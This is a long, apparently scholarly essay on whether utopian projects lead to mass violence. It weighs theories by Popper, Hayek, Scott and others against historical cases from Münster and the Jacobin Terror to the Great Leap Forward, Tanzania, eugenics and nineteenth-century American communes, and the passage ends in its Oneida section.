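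A believer can avoid this conclusion without valuing the ideal any less if they doubt that violence helps. If a campaign of killing tends to put ruthless people in charge, it makes a good society less likely. In that case *p* is negative, and a larger *V* strengthens the case against violence. A believer could also refuse to trade lives this way, as Popper does.

Pinker's second step is that people who obstruct an infinite good must seem infinitely evil. This is poor logic because it confuses the harm people cause with how wicked they are, and a mistaken opponent can do enormous damage without malice. The step is more plausible as psychology, and is close to what Berlin described.

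Mass violence can also happen without a utopian goal. Edge's *A History of Violence* (2011) records a talk in which Pinker distinguishes dehumanising people from demonising them, which means blaming them for choosing evil. Colonists dehumanised Native American children by comparing them to the eggs of lice, and used this to justify killing them. A violent movement can also have few believers. According to Daughter Number Three, Pinker thinks most people who take part in ideological violence go along because they are afraid or assume everyone else agrees.

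### Why ideology isn't enough

Many people with dangerous beliefs never hurt anyone, often because they can't. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott examines why well-meant schemes such as Soviet collective farming and forced resettlement in Tanzania did so much harm. He argues that a full-scale disaster requires four conditions together.

One condition is a state that has simplified society to administer it. Early kings knew little about who their subjects were or what they owned. Permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers changed that. Scott doesn't regard these tools as sinister, since a government needs them to run public health programmes as well as to round people up.

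Another condition is an ideology he calls high modernism, an excessive confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. High modernists relied on the prestige of science without adopting its scepticism, and they tended to think that a well-organised village should look tidy from above. The other two conditions are an authoritarian state willing to use all its power to carry out the design, and a civil society (the unions, churches, newspapers and other groups through which citizens organise themselves) too weak to resist. Wars, revolutions and economic collapse often produce both the authoritarian state and the weak civil society at once.

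Scott says that the utopian vision was not dangerous in itself and could lead to useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. He calls the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge programme of dams and regional development, the United States' high-modernist experiment. It moved thousands of families to make room for reservoirs, which was coercive, but far less so than the collectivisation of Soviet farms.

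Scott explains separately why the plans failed. Any working farm or factory depends on unwritten habits and improvisations, so production nearly stops when employees protest by following the rulebook exactly. A government that forces farmers to follow a simple plan loses the practical knowledge that made the old arrangement work. But failure doesn't necessarily lead to more force. Scott found that frustrated planners tended to retreat to model villages and model farms, which were easier to control.

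DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, treats James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* as the last stage of the Austrian school's long fight against central planning, which would make Scott an ally of Hayek. Scott rejects that conclusion because he thinks large companies impose uniformity much as states do, though a company's uniformity must be profitable. But companies rarely have their own police, so a company that wanted to impose a plan by force would usually need a government's help.

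Scott chose his cases because they went badly, so he can identify what they have in common but not how often the same four conditions occur without a disaster. He also limits himself to schemes meant to help people, and treats massacres between ethnic or religious groups as a different and less puzzling problem.

### The case for utopian thinking

In *The 'Authoritarian' Nature of Utopia*, Goodwin places Popper, Hayek and Talmon among critics whose views come from liberal-democratic culture. Defenders of utopia often feel that such critics judge the ideal society more harshly than the existing one. The sociologist Karl Mannheim made a version of this complaint in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), arguing that people who are comfortable in the existing order tend to call an idea utopian, meaning impossible, when it is impossible only within that order.

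The abolition of slavery is a good example. In the 1780s slavery was ancient, legal in much of the world and very profitable. In 1788 the British Parliament limited how many captives a ship could carry, a piecemeal reform that left the trade in place. Campaigners who wanted much more got Parliament to ban the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Abolition took far longer elsewhere. In the talk Edge published, Pinker noted that slavery was still legal in Saudi Arabia fifty years before he spoke.

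Popper could count abolition as support for his view, because slavery is a concrete evil and the campaigners attacked it directly. But the example also shows that people don't easily agree on the worst evils. Slave owners didn't agree that slavery was one, and in the United States it took a civil war to free the people they held. The owners had been using force all along, so a rule against imposing ideals by force can leave a great deal of coercion in place.

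Mannheim was much less convincing about how to keep a utopian government safe. Hayek quotes him as saying that a democracy can grant the state almost unlimited power without giving up democratic control. Hayek answers that parliament can supervise officials only when it has agreed on what they should do. If it hasn't, its members can only accept or reject the plan as a whole.

Later defenders of utopian thinking gave up the fixed blueprint. In *Utopia as Method* (2013), the sociologist Ruth Levitas treats utopia as a way of thinking through how a different society would work, partly to expose assumptions in present policies. Such a vision is provisional and open to argument, so nobody has to suppress criticism to protect it. This is a good answer to Popper, provided that supporters still treat the vision as provisional after they win an election.

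The historian Russell Jacoby, in *Picture Imperfect* (2005), distinguishes utopians who draw blueprints from those who long for a better world but refuse to describe it in detail. He also objects that critics blame utopians for killing that had more to do with nationalism and ethnic or religious hatred. Refusing to give details may help less than he hopes. A vague ideal doesn't specify where people should live, but it also means they can't check whether a leader who claims to be pursuing it is making progress.

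Erik Olin Wright, another sociologist, gave a more practical answer in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010). He asks whether a proposal is desirable, whether it would work, and whether it could be achieved from present conditions. He looks for evidence in existing projects, such as Wikipedia and the Mondragón worker cooperatives in Spain. If people can join an experiment voluntarily, its organisers don't need to use force against anyone, and they find out early if it fails.

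Volunteers are unusual, though, so a cooperative that works for them may not work for people who didn't choose it. Some ideals also can't start small, because they change the rules for everyone. Popper's and Hayek's warnings apply again here, but only to a single plan that covers a whole society and that people can neither revise nor refuse, which is a narrower case than the two sometimes suggest. Scott's theory needs the least revision, since he already accepts that utopian ideas can lead to reform when citizens can resist. Berlin and Pinker describe a real way people can talk themselves into killing, but neither shows that most people with an ideal do so.

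### What should separate peaceful projects from violent ones?

These theories predict observable differences. Several come from Hayek's view that elections alone don't protect people, because a majority can also use its power arbitrarily. Hayek wanted governments to follow rules announced beforehand. In a passage reprinted by FEE (2015), a free-market foundation, he adds that people are free only because control of production is divided among many owners acting independently.

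| What to look for | Suggests peace | Suggests force | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | Removing particular evils, open to revision | A fixed design for the whole society | Popper |
| Criticism | People can attack the aim itself | People can discuss only how to reach it | Popper |
| Refusal | People can leave or never join | Everyone has to take part | Hayek, Wright |
| Jobs, food and housing | Many independent providers | One authority controls them | Hayek |
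| Legal limits | Known rules bind the leaders | Leaders decide case by case | Hayek |
| Organised opposition | Strong enough to block or change the plan | Broken by war, revolution or collapse | Scott |
| Talk about opponents | They are mistaken or want something else | They are stupid or evil | Berlin, Pinker |
| Harm to people now | A reason to stop | The price of the future | Popper, Pinker |

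The theories sometimes predict different outcomes. Suppose a party with a detailed plan for an ideal society wins power in a country with free newspapers and strong unions. Scott would expect the party to bargain and its plan to turn into ordinary reform. Popper would expect trouble if the party refused to compromise on its aim, because it would have a growing reason to silence the newspapers. The most informative cases are therefore governments with ambitious ideals and strong opponents, rather than the dictatorships people usually cite.

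Some rows in the table are also better evidence than others. A government that jails its critics is already using force, so finding that such governments tend to be coercive would prove very little. It would be more useful to record, for the period before anyone was hurt, what leaders said about their opponents, who owned the land and whether people could leave, and then see which projects turned violent.

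## What happened when utopian movements controlled a state?

Some utopian movements have won control of a city or country, so historians can look for the point at which they turned to force. Their enemies wrote much of the record, and frightened officials wrote much of the rest. Most death tolls are therefore ranges, and their width often depends on judgements such as whether to count the victims of a famine that a government caused but didn't intend.

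### Münster, 1534–35

The Anabaptists, Protestants who baptised adults rather than infants, won the council elections in the German city of Münster in February 1534. They expected Christ to return soon and wanted to share their property as they believed the first Christians had. Their preachers had won converts by argument over the previous few years. Within days of the election, their prophet, a baker named Jan Matthys, made everyone who had refused adult baptism accept it or leave, in winter, without most of their belongings. When a blacksmith criticised him, Matthys had the man killed.

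The prince-bishop who ruled the region was already besieging the city. Matthys died in an attack on the besiegers in April, and his successor, a young tailor called John of Leiden, made slander and avarice capital crimes. He introduced polygamy, executed about fifty men who rebelled against it, and declared himself king. In June 1535, one of his sixteen wives, Elisabeth Wandscherer, told him that God couldn't want the city to starve while the court lived in luxury. She asked to leave, and he had her beheaded twelve days before the besiegers broke in.

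The Anabaptists probably executed dozens of people inside Münster, while hunger, fighting and the massacre at the end of the siege killed many more. Nobody has a good total, partly because nearly all the surviving accounts come from the Anabaptists' enemies. The most detailed eyewitness account is by Heinrich Gresbeck, who had helped the besiegers get in.

### The Jacobin Terror, 1793–94

The Jacobins wanted France to be a republic of equal and public-spirited citizens. Crowds massacred more than a thousand prisoners in Paris in 1792, but terror became government policy only in 1793, when France was fighting most of Europe and several of its own regions had revolted. The Law of Suspects, passed that September, let local committees arrest people for what they said or whom they associated with. In February 1794, Maximilien Robespierre told the national assembly that in a revolution virtue is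 powerless without terror.

The war explains much of the Terror, but not all of it. In June 1794, as the military danger was receding, a new law took away defendants' lawyers and left the Paris tribunal only two verdicts, acquittal and death. Executions in Paris then rose sharply until July, when Robespierre's colleagues, many of them afraid they would be next, overthrew him.

Donald Greer's 1935 count from court records, which historians still use, found 16,594 death sentences during the Terror. Including people who died in prison or were killed without trial brings the total to perhaps 35,000 or 40,000. More than half of the official executions took place in the west, where the government was fighting a civil war in the Vendée, and only about a sixth took place in Paris. The war killed around 170,000 of the region's inhabitants, according to a 2007 study led by Jacques Hussenet, so historians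 who count it as part of the Terror arrive at a toll several times larger.

### The Taiping Heavenly Kingdom, 1851–64

Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed China's civil service examinations, came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. He and his followers preached through the 1840s, fought local militias and government troops, and in January 1851 proclaimed a Heavenly Kingdom. Their land law of 1853, which they hardly ever carried out, promised every household land according to its size, with any surplus going to a common treasury.

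They enforced their moral rules more thoroughly. In Nanjing, their capital, they separated men from women, including married couples, and threatened to execute those who disobeyed, though their leaders kept many wives. They regarded the Manchus, the people of China's ruling dynasty, as demons, and killed most of those living in Nanjing when they captured the city.

The usual estimate of the Taiping war's toll is twenty million deaths. Ó Gráda (2011) notes in *Great Leap into Famine* that famine and disease caused most of them. The historian Cao Shuji compared local population records from before and after the war and put the loss above 70 million, though some of the people missing from the later records may have fled. The Qing dynasty's armies also massacred civilians and laid waste to the countryside, so *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts too much of the blame on one side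 when it attributes more than twenty million deaths to the Taiping holy war.

### Soviet collectivisation and the Great Purge

The Soviet government wanted to replace small private farms with large collective ones, partly to end what it saw as exploitation in the villages and partly to feed the workers in its new factories. It first relied mostly on persuasion, and by October 1929 fewer than one peasant household in ten had joined a collective. That winter Stalin announced that he would liquidate the kulaks, the better-off peasants, as a class. By March 1930, officials with armed support had enrolled more than half of all households.

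Stalin then published an article blaming overzealous officials and briefly let peasants leave the collective farms. By the summer, the share of peasants in collectives had fallen to less than a quarter. The departures were unusually clear evidence of what the peasants wanted, but the government responded by resuming collectivization. It deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks in 1930 and 1931.

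Officials kept taking grain after the harvests failed, and famine followed. The novelist Mikhail Sholokhov warned Stalin about starvation in southern Russia. In his 1933 reply, reproduced in the London Review of Books, Stalin accused the grain-growers of "waging a quiet war against Soviet power". His government had already barred peasants from fleeing Ukraine and the neighbouring Kuban region in search of food.

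Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate that the Soviet famine of the early 1930s killed up to 6.5 million people, a figure cited in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). Other estimates reach eight million or more. Death registration broke down in the worst areas. Stalin suppressed the 1937 census, which revealed how many people were missing, and had some of the statisticians shot. Historians also disagree about whether he meant to kill Ukrainians as a nation or was prepared to let any peasants die for the sake of the economic plan.

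Stalin launched the Great Purge of 1937–38 more out of fear of disloyalty in a coming war than to build an ideal society. The secret police gave each region quotas of people to shoot or imprison, and local officials often asked to raise them. Police records list 681,692 executions in those two years, about 85% of all those recorded between 1921 and 1953. The economist Michael Ellman estimated 950,000 to 1.2 million deaths in total, including those in camps and under interrogation.

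### The Great Leap Forward, 1958–62

China in 1957 was about the poorest country in the world. Ó Gráda cites estimates that its output per person was 4 to 6% of that in the United States. But conditions were improving quickly, and life expectancy had risen by twenty years since 1949, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. Mao Zedong concluded that much faster progress was possible. He wanted to overtake Britain within fifteen years and reach full communism before the Soviet Union. Huge communes would provide canteens, nurseries and "homes of happiness" for the elderly, and Mao expected the family to disappear eventually.

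China's Communist Party moved from persuasion to force over several years. At first, farmers shared tools and animals with about ten neighbouring families, mostly by choice. From late 1955 the party pushed them into cooperatives of about 250 households, which took over their land and animals, and in 1958 it pushed them into communes of about 5,500 households. Between these two steps, Mao invited criticism of the party and then punished the critics. In 1957 officials labelled half a million or more people "rightists" and sent many of them to labour camps. By the time the Great Leap Forward began, most of those who might have objected to it were in disgrace or had learned to keep quiet.

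Mao wanted to double steel output in one year, from 5.3 to 10.7 million tons. Villagers melted down their pans and tools in backyard furnaces, but most of the metal they produced was useless. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that about 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. The party told those who remained to plant seeds much closer together and to plough a metre deep.

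Mao's government also told people to kill sparrows, which eat grain. The biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao that sparrows also eat insects, and that Frederick the Great had tried the same thing in Prussia and ended up importing birds. Mao went ahead, and people killed about two billion sparrows in two years. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares counties that suited sparrows well with counties that suited them less. The two groups had similar harvests before the campaign. Afterwards, rice and wheat yields fell further in the counties that suited sparrows well, and death rates rose more. The paper estimates that the campaign caused nearly two million deaths. In 1960, when the sparrows were almost gone, Mao gave way to the scientists and replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. He could evidently accept a correction when it didn't threaten his authority.

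#### From false reports to famine

Officials who wanted to please Mao competed to announce record harvests. On 12 July 1958, Fujian province claimed a rice yield equivalent to about 24 tonnes per hectare, and by 5 September the record claim was about 450 tonnes, from Guangdong. Fan and colleagues give figures for 22 provinces, all of which exaggerated their total output that year. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13%, while Shandong reported about four times what it had grown. Mao began to worry about what to do with the surplus and suggested planting less grain, which farmers did in 1959.

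The 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller than the previous year's, but the state collected about 10% more grain. It fed the cities and exported a record 4.16 million tons, mostly to pay for industrial equipment. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole still had almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation. The food was in the wrong places, partly because of the state's rules for collecting grain.

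Suppose each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. Planners expect a fertile province to grow 400 kilograms per person and a poor one to grow 250, so they decide in advance to take 200 from the first and 50 from the second. Both harvests are then 30% smaller than expected. The fertile province grows 280 and keeps 80, while the poor one grows 175 and keeps 125. In this invented example, people are hungrier in the fertile province. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in the death rates, but only in the famine years. They attribute 32 to 43% of the deaths to this inflexible system.

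Other researchers emphasise different causes. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61% of the fall in grain output to moving resources into industry and taking so much grain from farmers that they were too hungry to work well. A 2011 paper by James Kung and Shuo Chen linked the famine to officials' hopes of promotion, but the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the paper may contain errors. Bad weather also played some part. These causes reinforced one another, so adding the percentages together would be a mistake.

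#### What happened to people who objected?

In July 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a tactful private letter about waste and exaggeration. Mao treated it as an attack, and the leaders meeting at the mountain resort of Lushan had to choose between the two men. Several who had shared Peng's doubts denounced him. Before the meeting, most of those present had wanted to extend the retreat from the communes already under way, so the meeting was probably the last good chance to avoid the worst of the famine. The New Republic's *The Monster* puts the number of people purged during the Great Leap Forward at 3.6 million.

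In the villages, the communal canteens gave local officials control over who ate. Inspectors in one Sichuan county reported that 80% of those who died had been refused food as a punishment. Scott, who listed a weak civil society among his four conditions for disaster, calls this control over food "the tyranny of the ladle" in the London Review of Books. A new registration system tied peasants to their villages, and militiamen beat many of those who tried to escape. In Xinyang, one of the worst-hit areas, the post office held back more than 12,000 letters asking for help.

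#### Did the leaders know?

Fan and colleagues try to infer what officials knew from how they moved grain. By 1959, provincial officials were returning more grain to peasants where the famine was worse, so they clearly knew about it. The central government didn't start favouring the worst-hit provinces until 1961, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that it had been deceived. But a government that knew about the famine and cared more about steel might have acted the same way.

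The historian Frank Dikötter takes the second view. In *Key Arguments*, a summary on his website, he calls the idea that the party misjudged the harvest "largely a myth" except in autumn 1958. He quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Another historian, Anthony Garnaut, replied that in context Mao was speaking metaphorically about cancelling half the country's industrial projects. If Garnaut is right, the quotation is not evidence that Mao chose to starve people.

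Ó Gráda's judgement of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" seems the fairest. Mao may not have known the scale of the famine until late 1960, but he had punished the people most likely to tell him. His ignorance caused a great many deaths. Deaths fell from more than ten million in 1960 to about two million in 1961, when the central government finally organised relief, even though the countryside kept less grain per person that year than in any other year of the famine.

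China's leaders eventually changed how they made policy as well as the policy itself. After 1978, Frank and colleagues note, they moved away from national campaigns and towards gradual experiments, roughly as Popper had recommended.

#### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Nobody counted deaths from the Great Leap Forward famine directly, so demographers estimate them by subtracting the number of people who would have died anyway from the total number of deaths. Specialists using this method had estimated between 18 and 32.5 million famine deaths before Dikötter published his figure of at least 45 million in 2010. He started from the highest of their estimates, which Cao Shuji had built from local histories, and raised it because party archives tended to record more deaths than those histories did.

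The famine's estimated death toll depends heavily on the assumed normal death rate. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed rate by one death per thousand lowers a three-year toll by about two million. Dikötter assumes a normal rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda considers this implausibly low for a country where the rate had been about 25 a decade earlier. He points out that if the Communists had cut it that far, they would have saved more than thirty million lives before the famine began.

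The Cato Institute's *There’s a mystery in China that’s decades old* calculates deaths from population totals instead. If the growth of the 1950s had continued, China would have had about 52 million more people in 1962 than it did. Subtracting the births that did not happen leaves 36 million deaths. The journalist Yang Jisheng, whose father starved in 1959, also arrived at 36 million, using local records and earlier estimates.

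A few Chinese scholars put the toll below five million. They argue that most of the missing people were migrants whom officials had counted twice and later removed from the registers. The Dublin Review of Books calls the lowest of these figures ridiculous, and all of them are hard to reconcile with the many local reports of villages dying out. The range of 18 to 32.5 million is probably the safest estimate, though Scott thinks even 45 million is "not preposterous".

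Most of these deaths may not count as mass killing, because it isn't clear that anyone intended them. Dikötter separately estimates that officials and militias killed two to three million people by beating, torturing or burying them alive. Ó Gráda calls such figures weakly supported guesses. But even a fortieth of Dikötter's lower figure would reach Valentino's threshold of 50,000 deaths, so the Leap almost certainly included a mass killing as well as a famine.

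### Cambodia and Tanzania

The Khmer Rouge and the government of Tanzania both moved millions of people to the countryside in the 1970s to create a socialist society of farmers, but they did it in very different ways.

The Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, on 17 April 1975, after five years of civil war and heavy American bombing. They wanted a self-sufficient country without money, markets or social classes, and planned to roughly triple rice yields. On the day they took the capital, their soldiers began forcing out its population of about two million, without first trying to persuade them. The new rulers called themselves Angkar, "the Organisation", and one of their slogans was that Angkar could not make mistakes. They worked people to exhaustion on too little food and executed former officials, members of ethnic minorities and eventually thousands of their own supporters.

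The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that about 1.7 million people, roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population, died under the Khmer Rouge before Vietnam's army drove them out in January 1979. The demographer Patrick Heuveline ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and got a middle estimate of 1.9 million deaths, with a likely range of 1.2 to 2.8 million. The range is wide because Cambodia held no full census between 1962 and 1998, and the civil war had already killed an uncertain number of people. Researchers also disagree about whether executions caused more than half of the deaths.

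Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, wanted scattered farmers to live together in villages, where they could share work, schools and clean water. He called this *ujamaa*, or familyhood, and said in 1968 that nobody could create such villages by compulsion. Few people moved. In November 1973 he announced that everyone had to live in a village by the end of 1976. Officials with trucks, and sometimes soldiers, moved at least five million people, and some burned houses so that the owners couldn't go back.

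Some people died, though no one has a reliable count, and historians have found nothing resembling a mass killing. Food production fell and Tanzania had to import grain, which it could do partly because foreign donors helped pay. Nyerere had broken his promise not to use compulsion, but he didn't treat reluctant farmers as traitors who deserved death. The government also largely gave up on communal farming when it failed. Nyerere retired voluntarily in 1985 and admitted that some of his policies had been mistakes.

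### Was Nazi Germany a utopian project?

Several historians consider Nazism a utopian movement. Eric Weitz's *A Century of Genocide: Utopias of Race and Nation* (2003) discusses the Nazis alongside Stalin and the Khmer Rouge. The Nazis had a detailed picture of an ideal society: a racially pure and healthy people with no class conflict and vast new farmland in eastern Europe. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman compared them to gardeners who plan a beautiful garden and treat some plants as weeds.

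Other scholars object that calling Nazism utopian makes it sound nobler than it was. The Nazis promised nothing to most of humanity, and hatred of Jews and the desire for conquest may explain their crimes better than any vision of a good society does. But a utopian project doesn't have to appeal to outsiders. The Nazis were trying to remake a whole society to fit their ideal, so Nazi Germany seems to belong among the utopian cases.

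Nazism is an unusual case among utopian movements. Popper argued that such movements turn to force because people disagree about the ideal. For the Nazis, getting rid of certain people was part of the ideal, so persuasion could never have been enough. They began jailing opponents within weeks of taking office in 1933, and moved from persecuting Jews to murdering them systematically in 1941. Estimates of the number of Jews they killed range from five million to just over six million, mainly because prewar populations in eastern Europe are uncertain and the killers shot many victims without recording their names. The Nazis also killed millions of other civilians and about three million Soviet prisoners of war.

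Counting Nazi Germany as a utopian movement shows that the danger isn't confined to socialists or to people who want equality. But the Nazi ideal itself required force, so including it makes the record worse evidence about idealists who would rather not hurt anyone. It may be best to give results both with and without Nazi Germany.

### Sterilisation in the name of science

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Francis Galton, who coined the word in 1883, mainly wanted to encourage able people to have more children. In 1907, Indiana passed the first law allowing the state to sterilise people without their consent, and about thirty other American states followed. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws, about a third of them in California.

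The US Supreme Court approved forced sterilisation in 1927, by eight votes to one, in the case of Carrie Buck. Virginia had labelled her feeble-minded and put her in an institution after she became pregnant. She said she had been raped. Later researchers found no sign that she was disabled, and her daughter made the honour roll at school.

Nazi Germany passed a sterilisation law in 1933, drawing on American examples, and sterilised about 400,000 people. From 1939 it also murdered disabled patients, probably more than 200,000 of them. Democratic socialists also supported sterilisation. Denmark passed a sterilisation law in 1929, Norway and Sweden in 1934, and Finland in 1935. Doctors in Sweden had carried out about 63,000 sterilisations by 1975. That total is fairly firm, but the number who were forced is disputed. Many people signed consent forms because signing was the only way to leave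 an institution or get an abortion, and others wanted the operation.

These laws are a difficult case for Popper's argument because they resembled piecemeal reform, except that nobody could reliably undo the operation. Their supporters had a limited aim, used ordinary legislation, and believed they were removing a particular evil, hereditary disease. Elections also gave little protection, because the victims were mostly poor or confined and few voters took their side. Organised opposition helped in some places. Britain's Parliament rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931, when the Catholic Church and much of the labour movement opposed the idea.

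### High ideals without terror

William Penn founded Pennsylvania in 1681 and called it a holy experiment. He was a Quaker, a member of a Protestant movement that rejected violence, and the English authorities had jailed him for his beliefs. He promised religious freedom and tried to buy land from the Lenape people instead of seizing it. He also limited the death penalty to murder and treason, while English law applied it to many other crimes. Quakers dominated the elected assembly for more than seventy years without creating a militia. When the colony went to war with the Lenape in 1756, several Quaker members gave up their seats rather than take part.

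Pennsylvania shows that people with a demanding ideal can govern for decades without terror, but plenty of coercion continued under their rule. William Penn enslaved people, as did many other Quakers, and the Quakers' Philadelphia Yearly Meeting didn't forbid its members to do so until 1776. In 1737 Penn's sons cheated the Lenape out of roughly a million acres.

The Nordic social democracies are a better test, because they were modern states with ambitious governments. In 1928 the Swedish politician Per Albin Hansson described his ideal as a "people's home", with no privileged or neglected members. His party led almost every government from 1932 to 1976. It pursued this ideal through taxes, public services and bargaining between unions and employers, and it left office when it lost the 1976 election.

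Swedish socialists had a plan that might have gone further. In the 1970s, union economists proposed gradually transferring ownership of large companies to worker-controlled funds. Tens of thousands of people marched against the idea in 1983, parliament passed a much weaker version, and a later government abolished it. Scott would have predicted this outcome for an ambitious party facing organised opponents. It also fits Popper's theory, because the party gave up its original aim rather than silence its critics.

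### What did the violent cases have in common?

| Case | War at the time | Earlier political violence | Organised opposition | Freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Münster | Siege | Persecution of Anabaptists | Expelled | Forced out at first, later trapped |
| Jacobin Terror | Foreign and civil | Massacres in 1792 | Armed revolts; legal opposition crushed | Those who fled faced death on return |
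| Taiping | Civil | Fighting with militias | The dynasty's armies | Deserters faced death |
| Soviet collectivisation | None | Civil war | Already destroyed | Blocked during the famine |
| Great Leap Forward | None | Civil war and purges | Silenced in 1957 | Blocked |
| Khmer Rouge | Border war | Civil war and bombing | Destroyed | Blocked |
| Nazi Germany | World war from 1939 | Street violence | Crushed in 1933 | Costly, then blocked in 1941 |
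| Tanzania | None | Little | Weak | Restricted, but loosely |
| Pennsylvania | None until the 1750s | Little | Rival factions in the assembly | Open |
| Sweden | Neutral | Little | Free parties, unions and press | Open, except in institutions |

War made several of these governments more violent, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Stalin and Mao caused the two largest famines discussed here in peacetime. Still, both men and many of their officials had won civil wars, and those officials were used to treating disagreement as treason. Every government in the table that killed on a large scale came to power amid violence or had recently lived through it. Nyerere had led a largely peaceful independence movement, which may be one reason his officials burned houses but didn't build death camps.

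The absence of effective opposition is a better predictor of how long a disaster lasted. Jacobins who feared for their own lives ended the Terror after little more than a year. In China, the people who might have stopped the Leap in 1959 had just seen Peng disgraced for criticizing it. But armed opposition often gave rulers an excuse for more killing, as in the Vendée. Critics who could vote, strike or publish seem to have restrained governments much more safely.

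The freedom to leave may have mattered most in the famines. Starving peasants had a chance of surviving if they could reach a town with food, but the Soviet and Chinese governments stopped them from leaving. Governments close their borders partly because conditions are already terrible, so closed borders are a result of those conditions as well as a cause. But the same pattern appears in democracies, where the people most exposed to forced sterilisation were patients in institutions, many of whom had to accept the operation before they could go home.

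## What happened in utopian communities that people could leave?

Small utopian communities are a useful comparison with utopian governments because there have been far more of them, and most had no army or police. In *19th century American utopias as destratification experiments*, the sociologist T. P. Schwartz counts over 100 communal experiments in the United States in that century, involving more than 100,000 people. Very few tried to make dissatisfied members stay, and many gave those who left enough money to start again elsewhere. Their founders were often as ambitious as revolutionaries, so the communities help show what happens when people pursue an ideal society but can't easily force anyone to stay in it.

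### Why did some communes last?

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter wanted to know what the hippie communes of her own time could learn from earlier ones. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), she compared 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860. She counted a commune as successful if it lasted at least 25 years, about a generation, and nine of the 30 did.

Kanter linked communes' survival to six kinds of practice. Members of the successful ones made sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol, meat or sex, and invested their property and labour in the group. They renounced outside relationships and built up a shared life through common work and ritual. They also submitted to practices such as public confession, which she called mortification, and came to feel that they belonged to something greater than themselves, which she called transcendence. Twaddle (1982), in *Group Mechanisms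 and Group Cohesion*, quotes her explanation of investment: people gave their profits to the group "so that leaving it would be costly".

That explanation makes her results hard to interpret. A commune may last because its members love it or because they can't afford to leave, and her test of success doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) collects several other criticisms. Kanter treated a commune that was celibate for part of its history like one that was always celibate. This matters because a commune that survived for 80 years had more time to try celibacy than one that collapsed after two. She also counted practices without measuring how strictly members followed them. Finally, the 25-year test does not account for what members were trying to achieve, so a commune that set out to run a good school for ten years,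 and did, would count as a failure.

The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied 200 American communes and found that 39% of the religious ones still existed twenty years after their founding, compared with 6% of the secular ones. To find out why, Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, gathered records of the rules that 83 nineteenth-century communes imposed. Religious communes that demanded more of their members survived longer, but extra demands made no clear difference to secular communes.

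Their theory is that demanding rules discourage free riders, who enjoy a group's benefits without doing their share. Someone who only wants free meals probably won't accept celibacy and a plain uniform to get them. Sosis suspects that such rules work better when people consider them sacred, because members of a secular commune are more likely to ask whether giving up coffee is worth it.

Religion may matter less to a commune's survival now. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other differences. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive. Most earlier studies had only compared religious communes with secular ones, so they may have attributed to religion the effects of other advantages,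 such as owning land.

These results don't show how often communes used force, because the researchers measured survival rather than threats or beatings. The modern data are especially unsuitable. Bader and colleagues took their communes from a directory that lists only nonviolent groups that let members leave, so their sample excluded communes that held people by force. Rubin and colleagues surveyed 215 communities through the same organisation, but usually one person answered for the whole community, so a frightened member would have had little chance to object and former members would have had none.

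### Three American experiments

Robert Owen, who had made his fortune in cotton mills, founded New Harmony in 1825 in an Indiana town he bought from a religious commune. Bureau of Public Secrets' *Communalism* calls it the first significant attempt at a purely secular community. Owen said he had come to introduce an entirely new state of society. He invited almost anyone to join, and about 800 people arrived within months. They argued about work, property and how to govern themselves. Some broke away to form their own communities on the same land, others went home, and the experiment was over by 1827.

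Owen's aim was at least as grand as that of many revolutionaries, but when people stopped believing in it, they could leave, and he had no way to bring them back. He lost most of his fortune, but he did not execute anyone or look for saboteurs.

The Shakers, a Christian sect whose founder Ann Lee brought them from England in 1774, demanded much more and lasted much longer. They were celibate, kept men and women apart, and owned everything in common. Schwartz found that they had almost complete economic equality. Because they had no children of their own, they depended on converts, orphans and children who came with a parent, and many of those children left once they grew up. Shaker numbers declined gradually after the Civil War, and by 1974 there were fewer than 50.

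Shakers who left could take back the property they had brought but couldn't claim wages. Someone who joined with nothing at 20 and left at 50 had no legal claim to anything for thirty years of work. Members agreed to this rule when they joined, but people at 20 can't always predict what they will want at 50.

Children hadn't agreed to live in these communities. In 1814 James Chapman took his three children from their mother, Eunice, and brought them to live with the Shakers in New York State. She was free to stay away from the Shakers, but only by living without her children. She spent more than three years trying to get them back, and succeeded only after the state legislature passed a special act in 1818 that ended her marriage and supported her claim.

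Oneida, which John Humphrey Noyes founded in New York State in 1848, controlled its members' private lives more closely. Noyes taught that people could become free of sin in this life. He replaced ordinary marriage with "complex marriage", in which all the adults were married to each other, and he treated an exclusive attachment between two people as a fault. Oneida also practiced a particularly direct form of what Kanter calls mortification, in sessions of mutual criticism where a member listened while others described what was wrong with their character.

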